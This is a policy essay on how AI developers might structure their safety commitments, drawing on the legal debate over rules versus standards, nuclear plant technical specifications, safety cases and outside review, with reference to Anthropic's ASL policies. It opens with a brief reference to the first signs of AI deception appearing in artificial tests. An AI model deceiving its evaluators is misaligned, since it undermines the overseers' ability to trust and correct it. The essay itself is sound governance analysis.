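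The exercise is a good way to notice how far people's sense of what is alarming has moved. But someone writing in 2020 could not have known whether the first signs of deception would come from a dangerous system or from a fairly weak one in an artificial test. The imagined commitment might be a warning that companies wrongly ignored, or a threshold set in the wrong place.

### Rules and standards

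Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because drivers know beforehand what they must do, while a duty to drive carefully is a standard because a court decides what it required only after someone has driven. Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually cost more to write, since lawmakers have to work out the right answer first. Standards tend to cost more to use, because people must predict how a court will apply them and the court must then decide.

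Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper therefore depends on how often it is applied. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 each time. After ten cases each has cost 110, and from the eleventh on the rule is cheaper.

When a developer first crosses an unfamiliar threshold, nobody has yet worked out which safeguards are needed. This favours a standard such as "appropriate mitigations". But the developer and its competitors then face the same question with every later model. Once several companies have filtered dangerous biology requests for a year, writing down a minimum requirement is easy and useful. Anthropic's current policy fits this pattern, since its most specific promise concerns filters it already runs.

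Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to do what the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. That matters for work that must start years ahead, such as security. He also distinguished when lawmakers decide from how much detail they include. Some complaints that a rule covers too much or too little are really about its lack of detail. A developer could address these by setting different requirements in advance for different uses of a model.

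In Kaplow's analysis, a separate authority such as a court applies the standard, but a developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards writes the standard, follows it and judges its own compliance. Because the developer does not have to prepare for a demanding judge, it loses much of the incentive that makes a standard work.

Even an independent regulator can find it hard to enforce a late decision. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that must decide how much capital banks should hold without knowing what compliance costs each bank. If the regulator waits and watches what many small banks do, it can learn their costs and set a better requirement. But a single large bank can exploit the delay by holding too little capital, knowing that by the time the regulator decides, a correction will cost more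 than it is worth.

The same could happen with AI safeguards. Imagine that a safeguard would prevent harm worth 10, and that it costs 6 to build in from the start but 12 to add to a finished system. A regulator deciding early would require it, but one deciding late would not, so a developer who expects a late decision has reason to leave it out. Frontier AI has a few large developers, and changing or withdrawing a model after launch is expensive. Kotowski and colleagues find that rules do better under these conditions, though their result assumes that the regulator will enforce its rule even after a company has defied it.

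When a developer regulates itself, waiting also loses its main benefit in this model, because the company already knows its own costs. But the model treats the size of the danger as known, and for AI that is often the biggest unknown. By waiting, a company can learn how dangerous an AI system is and which defences work. That is a sound reason to decide late, but it is a poor reason that adding the safeguard has become expensive in the meantime. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason a company is acting on unless it has stated beforehand what it was waiting to find out.

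### How nuclear plants do it

American nuclear plants have responses fixed in advance, with time limits in hours. Every reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working. Under the *Technical specifications* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, operators who don't meet one of these requirements must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit. The Code's newer rules for advanced reactors keep the same choice.

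The time allowed depends on what has failed. Containment sprays would cool the building around the reactor after an accident, and plants have two or more independent sets of them. If one set failed, the standard specifications for one reactor design gave operators 72 hours to repair it. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later prepared model documents for plants that wanted to extend this to seven days on the basis of technical analyses.

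Operators get less time if the backup has also failed. Under one set of changes that the NRC describes, they would have 24 hours in most cases and 8 hours for certain relief valves. They would not have to begin shutting down at once, because an immediate shutdown has its own risks.

If no remedy applies, for instance because every monitor for coolant leaks has failed, operators must follow a default shutdown schedule. Operators of boiling-water reactors must reach startup conditions within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37, according to the schedule quoted in a draft from TSTF, an industry task force that proposes changes to the specifications.

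A nuclear plant, like an AI developer, usually judges for itself whether it has met the trigger. Under the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, the clock normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant has fallen below a limit. The NRC's *Operability Guidance* describes a process for deciding whether damaged equipment can still do its job. But once the clock starts, operators cannot decide how many hours are appropriate for the response. If the reactor exceeds one of its basic safety limits, they must shut it down and may not restart it until the Commission agrees.

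This system addresses two of the objections to fixed responses. The hours can change when engineers learn more, as the containment spray example shows, but an outside authority has to accept the analysis. A fixed response can also allow for cases where stopping is more dangerous than continuing. For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the Code requires a shutdown "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety". An AI developer could write a similar exception for safety research or for monitoring a model already in use.

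AI developers lack some of the advantages that make this possible. Nuclear engineers understand how a spray system fails and can estimate how much risk three days without it adds. Each reactor has its own specifications, but the main manufacturers have developed standard versions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, so one analysis can serve many plants. The law also binds every operator, so being careful does not put a plant at a competitive disadvantage. Karnofsky has written that the situation might be different if there were broad political will for "treating AI like nuclear power".

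### Designs in between

A developer can fix minimum safeguards in advance and remain free to exceed them. This suits protections whose value is already clear, such as requiring a second person to approve access to model weights, or filters that several companies already run. The main dangers are that developers do no more than the minimum, or that it ties staff to an outdated method. The EU code of practice addresses the second problem by letting a company substitute another security control that achieves the same objective. The minimum also needs to include a test of how well the safeguards work.

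Another design makes a halt the default and lets the developer proceed only with a safety case showing that some combination of safeguards is sufficient. The company doesn't have to know years ahead which safeguards will work. Karnofsky favours something close to this as law. He would recommend that governments copy drug approval, in which a company chooses how to show that its product is safe but must show it. He objects, however, to one company binding itself while the others remain free.

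Writing the case is useful in itself. Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's 2025 report defending its ASL-3 safeguards, found that collecting the evidence in one place helped the company see where it was weakest. Later, when someone proposed weakening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

But a company that must halt if its safety case fails wants the case to succeed, and may write a one-sided argument. Karnofsky prefers risk reports partly for this reason, because a company can describe a high risk in them without triggering a penalty. This encourages candour but removes the consequence of finding a high risk. A developer could keep the halt and have outside experts challenge the safety case. It should also state beforehand how strong the argument must be, because otherwise the requirement is almost as vague as "appropriate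 measures".

Outside approval is the most direct remedy when a company judges itself. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that if-then commitments would probably depend, in the long run, on qualified auditors and regulation. Anthropic argues that there are no well-established organisations yet to review it. Karnofsky adds that many of Anthropic's employees have social ties to the groups that might review the company, and could become major donors to them. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create reviewers by committing to use them.

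The nuclear example suggests a less demanding first step, which is to require outside approval only for exceptions to the rules and restarts after a halt, rather than for every release. Those decisions should be rare, and they are where a company has most reason to favour itself. Until suitable outsiders exist, a board could make them, though a board is still part of the company.

Finally, a developer can set a date for defining the next standard, as long as it also says what happens if it misses the date. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in time, and OpenAI never set a date for its Critical standard. Magic's promise to halt development if its tests are late is a useful example. A similar clause could bar a developer from training models above a certain size until it has published the safeguards for the next threshold.

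A deadline sometimes forces a company to admit that it cannot build what the next threshold requires. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's staff found the ASL-4 goals so daunting that they could choose only between long shots and small improvements. If the company had published an ASL-4 standard in 2024, with an honest estimate of when it could meet that standard, governments and competitors would have learned of the gap perhaps two years before Anthropic cited it as a reason to change the policy.
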